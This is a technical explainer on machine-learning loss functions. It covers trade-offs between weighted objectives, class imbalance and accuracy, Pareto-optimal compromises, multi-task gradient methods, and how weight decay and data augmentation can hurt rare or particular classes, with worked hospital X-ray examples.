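# Competing objectives in loss functions and the gap between the written loss and what the user wants

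## What a training loss says and what its author expects

In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that turns a model's mistakes on a set of examples into a single number. Training adjusts the model to make that number small. The formula often has several parts. One may measure how badly the model fits the examples and another how complicated the model is, while multipliers may give mistakes on some kinds of example more weight than mistakes on others. These parts can conflict, and because training works on their sum, an improvement in one can offset a deterioration in another. The person who wrote the formula may have expected something different, such as a minimum standard on every part, or good behaviour in a respect that the formula leaves out.

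Some gap between the written loss and what its author wants is almost unavoidable. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains that the usual design of learning algorithms forces people to write down a simplified proxy for what they want. For example, someone who wants a program to classify any image correctly instead trains it to misclassify as few images as possible in a given collection. The proxy is good enough for many tasks, which is one reason people forget that it is a proxy.

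### How a classifier learns

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares them to knobs in its *Introduction*. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, for instance chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy". Most classifiers compute a score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, an image's scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%.

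The standard loss for such a model is cross-entropy. On a single image, it equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37; if it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss, which grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. If a blurred photograph has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt, the expected loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly 60% and 40%, and higher when the model is either more or less confident than that.

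Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). On the chicken image, the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so one step raises the chicken's score and lowers the other two.

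People usually judge even a simple classifier by its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, but train it to minimise cross-entropy. A tiny change in a parameter hardly ever flips a label, so accuracy stays flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute, but it can change while the number of correct labels does not, and it can keep falling after every label is right.

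### Fitting the examples and coping with new ones

A model with a low loss on its training examples may still perform poorly on others. To measure the difference, practitioners hold back some examples during training and test the model on them afterwards. The difference was large in an experiment in Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, which trained a model to predict a number from 200 input features. Training used 300 artificial examples with random noise in their answers, and the loss was half the squared error. Because of the noise, even a model with the true parameters would have had an expected loss of 0.5. The trained model's loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on its training examples, which means it had partly memorised the noise. On 1,000 new examples, its loss reached a low of 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three passes through the training data and then climbed, typically ending between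 1.1 and 1.9. A model that always predicted the same number would have had a loss of about 1.5.

Regularisation is the general name for measures that restrain a model's complexity so that it does better on new data. Weight decay, the most common kind, adds a penalty for large parameter values. The same textbook chapter motivates it with two thermometers hanging side by side. A model can add their readings with multipliers of 1 and 1, or it can use 501 and −499. In normal conditions the two versions give nearly the same output, but the second one magnifies every tiny disagreement between the thermometers. The squares of the multipliers add up to 2 in the sensible version and to 500,002 in the other, so even a faint penalty on squares settles the choice. In the experiment with 200 features, weight decay brought the loss on new examples to roughly 0.75 to 1.05 and kept it there however long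 training ran. (Stopping the unpenalised run after two or three passes would have done nearly as well, but the training loss gives no hint of when to stop.)

Class weights can enter the same formula. With them, a typical training loss for a classifier looks like this:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{y_i}\,\bigl(-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $n$ for the number of training examples. Example $i$ consists of an input $x_i$ and its correct class $y_i$, and $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The multiplier $c_{y_i}$ is the class weight, which is 1 for every class in ordinary training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to X-ray classifiers when the weight for one disease is 99 times the weight for the other classes. The data term is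 everything before the plus sign, and the penalty $\Omega(\theta)$ comes after it. For weight decay, the penalty is half the sum of the squared parameters, usually leaving out the constant offsets. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the parameters small. The penalty vanishes at $\lambda = 0$, and the penalised parameters shrink to zero as $\lambda$ grows without limit. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the penalty multiplies each penalised parameter by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, which is why the method is called weight "decay".

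Somebody has to choose $\lambda$. In the textbook experiment, a statistical formula gave one third, but only because the data was artificial, so its noise level and the size of the true parameters were known. With real data, practitioners usually try several values and keep the one that does best on held-back examples, so the choice depends on how they measure performance.

Some regularisation does not appear in the loss formula. Data augmentation, for example, trains the model on altered copies of the data, such as cropped or mirrored images. The loss is then summed over these copies, so the model has to give a cropped photo of a cat the same label as the full photo. Readers therefore need to look at the data as well as the equation to know what a training run minimises.

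### Accuracy when one class is rare

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 10 show pneumonia. The base rate of pneumonia, its share of all the examples, is 1%. This figure is realistic because Autor and colleagues report a rate of about 1% in the training data of one earlier X-ray application and 0.3% in their own.

Accuracy is the share of all images that get the correct label. A model that always answers "healthy" is right on 990 of the 1,000 images, an accuracy of 99%. Google gives the same arithmetic in its teaching material for developers and describes such a model as scoring 99% "despite being useless". Per-class accuracy (also called recall) is the share of correct labels within one class. For this model, it is 100% on healthy patients and 0% on patients with pneumonia. Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, here 50%, which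 is the expected score from tossing a coin for each patient.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a less crude model performs. Another of Google's examples is a tumour classifier that correctly identifies 90 of 91 benign tumours but only 1 of 9 malignant ones. Its accuracy is 91%, the same as if it called every tumour benign, while its class-balanced accuracy is 55%.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, notes that ordinary and class-balanced accuracy are equal when all classes are equally common. Otherwise, class-balanced accuracy is ordinary accuracy with examples weighted by class. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) contains a short proof for two classes. If $N$ examples include $n$ from the rare class, each rare example has weight $N/(2n)$ and each common one has weight $N/(2(N-n))$. For the hospital, the weights are 50 for each patient with pneumonia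 and about 0.505 for each healthy one, a ratio of 99 to 1. Using class-balanced accuracy therefore means treating one missed pneumonia as being as bad as 99 false alarms, which may be wrong, though few people who report the measure would describe their choice that way. *A Skew-Sensitive Evaluation Framework for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2020) argues that the measure works well only when every class is equally important, and proposes explicit importance weights for other cases.

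### The written loss, the reported score and the user's intent

The written loss, the reported score and user intent are easy to confuse. The written loss is the formula that training minimises, with all its terms and weights. The reported score is the figure that someone publishes or reads afterwards, such as accuracy. User intent is what the person who commissions or writes the loss expects the trained model to do, including whatever they never wrote down. Even in the textbook experiment, the written loss and the reported score differ on purpose. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty, but the score on new examples leaves out the penalty so that results for different values of $\lambda$ remain comparable.

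The hospital's X-rays show how the three can differ. Suppose 950 of the images are plainly healthy and the other 50 look suspicious, including all 10 cases of pneumonia. No model can tell which of the suspicious images show pneumonia. A constant model outputs a 1% probability of pneumonia for every image. A calibrated model outputs 20% for the suspicious images, which is the true rate among them, and practically zero for the rest. An exaggerating model outputs 90% for the suspicious images and practically zero for the rest. Turning these probabilities into labels also requires a threshold, and *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes 50% as the usual one.

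| Model | Threshold for "pneumonia" | Average cross-entropy | Accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | Pneumonia cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 0.056 | 99% | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| Calibrated | 50% | 0.025 | 99% | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| Calibrated | 10% | 0.025 | 96% | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| Exaggerating | 50% | 0.093 | 96% | 98% | 10 of 10 |

The constant model can be a good solution to the written loss. A very high $\lambda$ pushes all the penalised parameters practically to zero, so the image no longer affects the output and only the unpenalised offset remains to be adjusted. Cross-entropy is lowest when the offset makes the model predict the base rate, 1%, for every image. Gradient descent has then minimised the loss as intended, and the model is 99% accurate, but it misses every patient with pneumonia.

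Leaving the penalty aside, the calibrated model makes the written loss as low as these images allow. But at the usual 50% threshold, its accuracy and class-balanced accuracy are the same as the constant model's, because 20% is still below the threshold. The fault lies in the threshold, which nobody matched to the hospital's purpose, and not in what the model learned. Autor and colleagues give the example of a user for whom a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a user should raise an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 1%. At a threshold of 10%, the calibrated model catches all ten patients and raises 40 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as 1, its errors total 40, compared with 990 for the constant model, although its accuracy is three points lower.

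The exaggerating model does worse on cross-entropy than the useless constant model, yet it catches every case. It would satisfy a hospital that only wants a list of patients for a second look. But it would mislead a doctor who reads the 90% as a probability and starts treatment because of it, since four out of five of those patients are healthy. The hospital may never have said which use it intended.

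Better optimisation would not close such gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, observe that a model can minimise the expected loss exactly and still miss an important requirement, either because the loss penalises the violation too little or because the relevant situations are too rare in the data. Their example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. One model predicts slightly better how people position themselves on wide, empty roads, while another responds better to rare hazards. The first model can have the lower average imitation loss even though it is catastrophically worse at what the designers care about.

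*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced two terms that AI safety researchers use for mismatches between objectives and intentions. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what its author wants, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained model pursues. The X-ray failures look at first like outer alignment failures, but the boundary between the two is fuzzy, according to the entry on the term on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place.

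When a written loss contains demands that cannot all be met, the numbers in the formula determine which one gives way. Somebody chose those numbers or left them at their defaults, perhaps without knowing that the demands conflicted. The user, here the hospital, may not find out which demand gave way, a problem economists know from delegated work. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) compares the alignment of AI systems to a car owner's dealings with a mechanic, where trouble comes from differing aims together with information that the owner lacks. A loss function has no motive to overcharge anyone, but the hospital can lack information just as the car owner does. If it sees only accuracy, it will prefer the model that misses all ten patients, at 99%, to the one that finds them, at 96%.

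## How a weighted sum settles a conflict between objectives

Most written losses with several objective terms are weighted sums, which multiply each term by a fixed number and add the results. With two terms, the loss is $L_1 + \lambda L_2$, where both terms depend on the same parameters. In weight decay, $L_1$ is the data term and $L_2$ is the penalty. Much of the research on weighted sums concerns models that learn several tasks at once, with one term per task. Researchers in that field call the method linear scalarisation.

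### The multiplier as an exchange rate

At the minimum of the total, no small change in the parameters makes the total any lower. Its slope is therefore zero in every direction:

$$\nabla L_1 + \lambda \nabla L_2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla L_1 = -\lambda \nabla L_2$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Suppose $\lambda$ is 3 and some tiny adjustment to the parameters would lower $L_2$ by 0.01. At the minimum, the same adjustment raises $L_1$ by 0.03, so the total does not change. If it raised $L_1$ by only 0.02, the total could still fall and training would not be finished. So $\lambda$ is an exchange rate, the number of units of $L_1$ that one unit of $L_2$ is worth.

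A model with a single parameter $w$ shows the consequences. Let the loss be

$$J(w) = (w-1)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

The data term $(w-1)^2$ is lowest at $w = 1$ and the penalty $w^2$ is lowest at $w = 0$. The slope of the total is $2(w-1) + 2\lambda w$, which is zero at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, training ends at $w = 0.5$, where each term equals 0.25 and the total is 0.5. Reducing either term to zero would give a total of 1, so the model with the lowest total minimizes neither term. A $\lambda$ of 1/9 moves the solution to 0.9, with a data term of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.81. A $\lambda$ of 9 moves it to 0.1, with a data term of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.01.

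The values of $w$ from 0 to 1 form the trade-off curve of this problem, also known as the Pareto front. It contains every model that nobody can improve on one objective without making it worse on another. A model with $w = 1.2$ is not on the curve, because $w = 1$ is better on both terms. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) notes that minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always leads to a point on the curve. The compromise at that point may still be unacceptable to the person who asked for the model.

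### Demands that agree, trade off or exclude each other

Whether a compromise is acceptable depends on how much of each loss the user can tolerate, and the formula contains no such limits. If both terms are lowest at the same parameter values, the question does not arise and every $\lambda$ gives the same answer. This can happen in large networks. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, point out that a wide enough network can fit all its tasks as well as possible at once, whatever the weights. (Extra width does not remove the conflict between fitting noisy data and keeping the parameters small.)

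More often the terms trade off. Suppose the user of the one-parameter model would accept a loss of up to 0.36 on each term. The data term is low enough when $w$ is between 0.4 and 1.6, and the penalty is low enough when $w$ is between −0.6 and 0.6. Every $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore satisfies both, and training ends in that range for any $\lambda$ between two thirds and 1.5. With $\lambda = 4$, training ends at $w = 0.2$, where the data term is 0.64, so the user gets an unacceptable model even though acceptable ones exist.

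Now suppose the user tolerates only 0.09 on each term. The acceptable ranges for $w$ shrink to 0.7–1.3 and −0.3–0.3, which do not overlap, so no choice of $\lambda$ or better optimiser can satisfy both limits. At $\lambda = 1$, training still returns $w = 0.5$ and a total of 0.5, the result the more tolerant user accepted. The user cannot tell from these two numbers that the stricter request was impossible.

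Real requirements can be incompatible too. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) discuss an example from fairness research, based on an equation by Alexandra Chouldechova. Suppose a classifier looks for a condition that 10% of one group and 30% of another have. If 75% of its flags are correct in both groups and it misses 20% of the true cases in each, the equation implies that it wrongly flags about 3% of the people without the condition in the low-rate group and 11% of those in the other. No such classifier can also have equal false-alarm rates. Allowing small differences between the groups may make the requirements compatible. Dai and Xiao cite work by Bell and colleagues on 18 datasets, which found many models that came close to equality on several such measures.

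### Compromises that no weights can select

An acceptable model may exist that a weighted sum cannot pick, whatever the weights. Suppose only three models are available. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on two objectives, model B has 0.6 and 0.6, and model C has 1 and 0. B is on the trade-off curve, since A and C are each worse than B on one objective. Let $a$, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the first loss and $1-a$ the weight on the second. The totals are $1-a$ for A, 0.6 for B and $a$ for C. Either $a$ or $1-a$ is always at most 0.5, so B never has the lowest total.

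| Weight on the first loss | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A and C |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | A |

For B to have the lowest weighted sum, both $a$ and $1-a$ would have to exceed 0.6, which is impossible because they add up to 1. A user who cannot accept a loss above 0.7 on either objective needs B, but no choice of weights will select it. As the weight passes 0.5, the result jumps from one extreme to the other.

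Plotting the options with one loss on each axis shows why. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and minimising the total means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches the last available point. B lies on the far side of the line between A and C from the origin, so the sliding line always finishes at A or C. If B's losses were both 0.4, it would lie on the origin's side of the line between A and C, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

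A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. If the set of achievable losses is convex, the trade-off curve has no dents, and *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) states that every point on it has weights that select it. If the set is not convex, some points may be out of reach, and *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states that weighted sums find solutions only on the convex part of the curve. The curve in the one-parameter example has no dents, so varying $\lambda$ reaches every compromise between 0 and 1. For neural networks, there is no guarantee that varying the weights reaches every compromise.

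Hu and colleagues proved that the problem arises even in simple linear networks where all tasks share one layer and each has its own output. When the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks compete for it. In the two cases the paper analysed (a single unit, and one unit fewer than the number of tasks), weighted sums generally miss part of the trade-off curve, including balanced compromises. They then trained 100,000 such models with random loss weights to predict three torques in a robotics dataset. The solutions clustered where the model did well on only one or two of the three. An algorithm called MGDA, which looks for steps that lower every loss at once, found balanced solutions in the region the weighted sums had left empty. The proof does not cover the non-linear networks used in practice, and Hu and colleagues are careful not to recommend MGDA in general.

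As a remedy, they also propose choosing at random between two trained models for each input. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average loss of 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than B for a user who cares about averages. But every input still goes to a model with the worst possible loss on one objective, so the coin toss doesn't help a user who wanted B in order to avoid this.

### Conflicting gradients and unequal scales

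Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that a small gradient descent step on one loss increases the other. In the one-parameter example, both terms push $w$ in the same direction when it is above 1 and in opposite directions when it is between 0 and 1. The formula for the minimum implies that, wherever two terms trade off, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions at the end of training, so conflict at that stage doesn't mean that training went wrong.

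Two losses can conflict and still both decrease in the same step. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of its two losses are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), which are about 117 degrees apart. Their sum is (0.5, 1), and a small step against it lowers both losses. If the second loss is multiplied by ten, as a change of units might do, its gradient becomes (−5, 10). The angle stays the same, but the sum is now (−4, 10), and a small step against it lowers the second loss and raises the first.

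The total still falls, so a chart of it shows steady progress. The same thing happens in the one-parameter example. If training starts at $w = 1$ with $\lambda = 1$, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 while the data term rises from 0 to 0.25. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) report this pattern, which they call cross-objective interference, in several language models. They also derive a test for training that reinforces high-scoring outputs. For a small enough step, an objective improves if the outputs with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective, and gets worse if they tend to do badly on it.

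A loss's scale is easy to overlook because equal weights look neutral. Recording distances in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a squared error by 10,000, so the distance loss counts for far more under the same weights. Xin and colleagues found a natural example in CityScapes, a collection of street scenes, where a model had to label the parts of an image and estimate distances. The labelling loss was about ten times the distance loss, and most of the best compromises gave the labelling loss a weight below 0.2. Automatic weighting can also fail. In *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, Subedi (2026) tested a popular method that learns the weights during training. When the scale of the losses grew by a factor of 1,000, its score fell from 0.780 to 0.637. Subedi's own method, which adjusts for scale, stayed at about 0.78, though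 this was a small artificial test with three runs per setting.

The size of the tasks' gradients seems to matter more than the angle between them. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, found that uneven performance across tasks correlated with differences in gradient size, not with angle. Rescaling the losses to even out those sizes worked about as well as a compute-intensive search for the best weights. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, compared 19 sets of weights and found that the better ones produced gradients of similar size. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found little relation between conflict and performance.

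### Gradient methods against tuned weights

Many researchers have nevertheless tried to do better than a weighted sum by changing the gradients themselves. PCGrad, one of the best-known methods, removes the part of each gradient that points against another gradient. In the two-parameter example, it turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.4) and (−5, 10) into (0, 10). The new sum is (0.8, 10.4), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

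But when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both completely and training stops. In the one-parameter example, this happens everywhere between 0 and 1, so a model that started at 0.9 would stay there. No one has to choose an exchange rate, but the compromise is then determined by where training starts.

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on the whole family of methods. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, compared several of them with a plain unweighted sum, with ordinary regularisation added to the sum where it helped. None of the methods was consistently better, and most took more time and memory because they need a separate gradient for each task. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, using 54 runs to trace the trade-off curve of weighted sums. The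 gradient methods all landed at different points on that curve, and none was better than what some choice of weights could achieve.

Xin and colleagues attribute the improvements reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, published error rates for the same method ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. The ranking of methods also depended on how the reader weighted the two languages. MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the final score, but PCGrad won when both languages counted equally.

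More recent work has not changed this conclusion. Yang and colleagues tested about ten methods on three datasets, and fixed weights from a 20-trial search had the best average result on each dataset. One dataset was NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes in which the model must label regions, estimate distances and determine which way each surface faces. The table gives some of the results. The last two columns compare each model with three separate models, one for each task, and "total decline" is the sum of the drops in performance, ignoring any gains.

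| Training method | Labelling score (higher is better) | Distance error | Surface angle error | Average gain | Total decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 40.1 | 0.61 | 24.1° | – | – |
| Plain sum | 40.9 | 0.52 | 27.3° | −1.0% | 18.9% |
| Searched weights | 44.3 | 0.52 | 24.4° | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| PCGrad | 42.0 | 0.54 | 26.5° | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| FairGrad | 40.3 | 0.51 | 24.0° | 6.4% | 1.0% |

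For a user who mainly wants no task to get worse, FairGrad, a gradient method, is a better choice than the searched weights, although its average is slightly lower. FairGrad needs one training run, while the search needs 20 and uses about eight times as much compute. The figures for searched weights are also the best of 20 attempts, so they may slightly overstate how well the method performs.

Papers continue to make strong claims for new gradient methods. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports an average gain of 5.13% over separate models on one benchmark and describes its method as state of the art. Its baselines include plain linear scalarisation, which on NYUv2 was far easier to beat than a sum with searched weights. Guo and colleagues found that the ranking of existing methods changed between datasets. In Subedi's 2026 experiments on NYUv2,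 no method won on every measure, and Nash-MTL, which treats each step as a bargain between the tasks, performed worse overall than fixed weights.

There is little evidence that gradient methods achieve better average performance than well-tuned weights. They can avoid the search for good weights, though, and Hu and colleagues have shown that some of them can reach compromises that no choice of weights selects, at least in small linear networks.

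### Conflict as a regulariser

Dai and Xiao see conflict between objectives as useful. They argue that developers should keep measures of an AI system's fairness, privacy and robustness even when those measures contradict each other. A model trained on a single measure tends to exploit quirks of that measure and of the training data. Exploiting a quirk to improve one measure often worsens another, so a model trained on both gains less from doing so and should cope better with new data. On this view, removing a term to make the formula consistent also removes a safeguard against such exploitation. Dai and Xiao also argue that different measures represent the values of different people, and this argument does not depend on training results.

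The claim about new data does need results, and the cited ones are weak. PCGrad reportedly improved labelling on NYUv2 by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the distance error. But PCGrad works by removing conflict between gradients, so any improvement suggests that the conflict was harmful. In tests by Yang and colleagues, PCGrad beat the plain sum by only 1.1 points on labelling and was slightly worse on distance. Weights found by search beat PCGrad on both.

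Dai and Xiao's second example comes from medical imaging, where a privacy requirement reportedly improved results at outside hospitals by 5% and lowered them by 2% on the original test data. They describe this as adding a privacy loss. However, the technique is differential privacy, which usually works by limiting the influence of each training example and adding random noise to the gradients. That may well prevent memorisation, but it is not a conflict between two terms of a loss. Their third example, removing gender cues from text classification, cites a fairness paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro. Elsewhere they describe that paper as adjusting a model's predictions after training, which is not joint training on two objectives.

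They also argue mathematically that conflicting gradients partly cancel and so prevent any one loss from dominating. The two-parameter example contradicts this, because the gradients still conflict after the change of scale, yet the combined step follows the larger one so closely that the other loss rises. If conflict itself improved performance on new data, models with more conflict should also do better, but *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* did not find that they do.

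More convincingly, Dai and Xiao point out that conflicting objectives often leave a range of nearly equally good models, from which a user can pick a fairer or simpler one. A single run on a weighted sum produces only one model, so this is a good reason to train several and compare them on every measure.

Weight decay is the best support for their position, though they do not use it as an example. It conflicts with the data term, yet it helped in the textbook experiment with 200 features because the penalty fell mostly on memorised noise, which the user did not want. A far larger penalty also conflicts with the data term, but it produces the hospital's useless constant model.

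## How regularisation improves the average at the expense of some classes

Weight decay penalises a parameter only for its size, whether it captures a real pattern or noise. The model usually keeps real patterns because shrinking their parameters would raise the data term. But if a pattern matters for only a few examples, losing it barely changes the average loss, so even a moderate penalty can remove it.

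### Logistic regression with ten positive examples

Logistic regression is a simple classifier for two classes. It computes a score $b + wx$ from an input $x$ and converts the score into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-(b+wx)})$. For the hospital's 1,000 X-rays, $x$ is 1 for the 50 suspicious images, which include all 10 cases of pneumonia, and 0 for the 950 plainly healthy ones. The loss is the average cross-entropy plus a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$, which applies to the weight $w$ but not the intercept $b$.

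Setting the slopes to zero gives one equation for the intercept and one for the weight:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_i p_i = \frac{10}{1000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda w = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that patient $i$ has pneumonia, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. The intercept's equation makes the average prediction equal the base rate of 1%, whatever the value of $\lambda$. In the weight's equation, only the suspicious images contribute to the sum, which cannot exceed 10 because only 10 patients have pneumonia. The weight is therefore at most $0.01/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight shrinks towards zero and the fitted model approaches the constant model, which predicts 1% for every patient.

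Now suppose the hospital adds the class weights of 50 and 0.505 that give both classes equal influence. The intercept's equation then makes the weighted average of the predictions 50%. A heavy penalty still pushes $w$ to zero, so every patient ends up with a prediction of 50%. Solving the equations for several penalties gives these results:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Ordinary loss, suspicious image | Ordinary loss, plain image | Class-weighted loss, suspicious image | Class-weighted loss, plain image |
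|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 20% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 12.7% | 0.4% | 94.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 87.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 67.2% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 52.7% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50.3% | 49.7% |

With almost no penalty, the class weights multiply the predicted odds of pneumonia by 99. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 25 to 1, so the prediction for a suspicious image rises from 20% to 96% and crosses the usual 50% threshold. This adds no information about the images, and anyone who knows the class weights can divide the odds by 99 to get back to 20%. But if the penalty is strong enough to give every patient the same prediction, no correction can recover which patients the doctor should look at.

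With class weights, it takes a larger penalty to do the same damage. The ten patients with pneumonia now account for half of the data term, which raises the upper limit on $w$ from $0.01/\lambda$ to $0.5/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, $w$ is 4.3 with class weights and 0.9 without them. A large enough penalty still pushes the predictions for all patients towards the same value.

In this example, the suspicious images keep a slightly higher prediction than the others at every finite penalty, so a precisely placed threshold could still separate them. That is no longer true once the images contain several kinds of clue. Suppose 4 patients show a rare sign, and 3 of them have pneumonia. Another 200 patients show a common sign, and 7 of them have pneumonia. Nobody shows both signs, and the remaining 796 patients are healthy. Without a penalty, logistic regression predicts a 75% chance of pneumonia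 for patients with the rare sign and 3.5% for those with the common one.

Under a heavy penalty, all predictions are close to 1%, and the weight's equation makes each weight proportional to the number of pneumonia cases with that sign, minus 1% of the patients who show it. This gives 3 − 0.04 = 2.96 for the rare sign and 7 − 2 = 5 for the common one. The rare sign gets the smaller weight because only four patients show it, even though it is much better evidence. As a result, the model now ranks patients with a 3.5% risk above patients with a 75% risk. Moving the threshold cannot correct this order, and class weights do not prevent the reversal.

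### Rare classes in neural networks

Large networks can lose the distinctions between rare classes in a similar way. The last layer of a classifier stores a list of numbers for each class, which can be pictured as an arrow. The rest of the network turns an image into another arrow, and a class gets a high score when its arrow and the image's arrow point the same way. In 2021, Fang and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the image arrows can move freely. As Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero explain in *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), the class arrows spread out evenly when the loss includes regularisation and all classes are equally common. If some classes are much rarer than others, their arrows can collapse onto each other.

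This effect is called minority collapse. If the arrows for two rare diseases coincide, both diseases get the same score on every image, so softmax gives them equal probabilities. The model may still detect that a patient has one of the two, but it can't distinguish between them. The result describes the best possible solution of a simplified problem, so it shows that perfect optimisation would not prevent collapse, but it doesn't prove that a particular trained network has collapsed.

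Pinto and colleagues looked for a related effect in language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, most of them rare. The researchers trained two of Apple's OpenELM models, with 270 million and 3 billion parameters, and two Qwen2 models, with 500 million and 1.5 billion, on film reviews. They used a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens and weight decay settings between 0 and 2, and repeated each configuration with five random seeds.

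They measured the loss in two ways. The usual average counts every position in the text equally, so common tokens dominate it. The token-balanced average takes the mean loss for each token in the vocabulary, then averages those means. As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the usual average rose 33%, from 0.051 to 0.068, while the token-balanced average rose almost 150%, from 0.066 to 0.163. Weight decay hardly affected the loss on common tokens, which the models also learned faster.

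Pinto and colleagues conclude that weight decay silently harms rare tokens. Their figures support this for the training text, but training loss is a poor measure of harm. A loss of 0.051 means that the model had almost memorised the reviews, and each token in the rarest group appeared as the prediction target only one to three times. Memorising a word that occurs once may not help at all with new text, and weight decay is partly meant to prevent such memorisation. Token-balanced accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so the models mostly became less confident about rare tokens and seldom got them wrong. At a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting for large language models, the token-balanced loss was 0.070, close to its value without the penalty.

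The experiment is more convincing as a warning against tracking only the average training loss. Most of the change would not have shown up in that average, because the tokens that changed most contribute least to it.

### Large losses on balanced data

Regularisation can also reduce accuracy on some classes when all classes are equally common. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun showed this in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nearly all the classes have the same number of training images.

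Their main experiment varied data augmentation. During training, the program cropped each photograph to a random piece and enlarged that piece. They strengthened the cropping by lowering the minimum share of the photograph that a piece could contain from 100%, which means no cropping, to 8%, the usual default, and averaged the results of 20 training runs. Stronger cropping improved average accuracy, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

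The researchers also varied weight decay and tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Both techniques raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others, even though neither alters the images. The class-dependent effects therefore do not arise only because cropping can remove the object that the label names. Such effects also appeared in other networks (DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer), though their extent varied a great deal.

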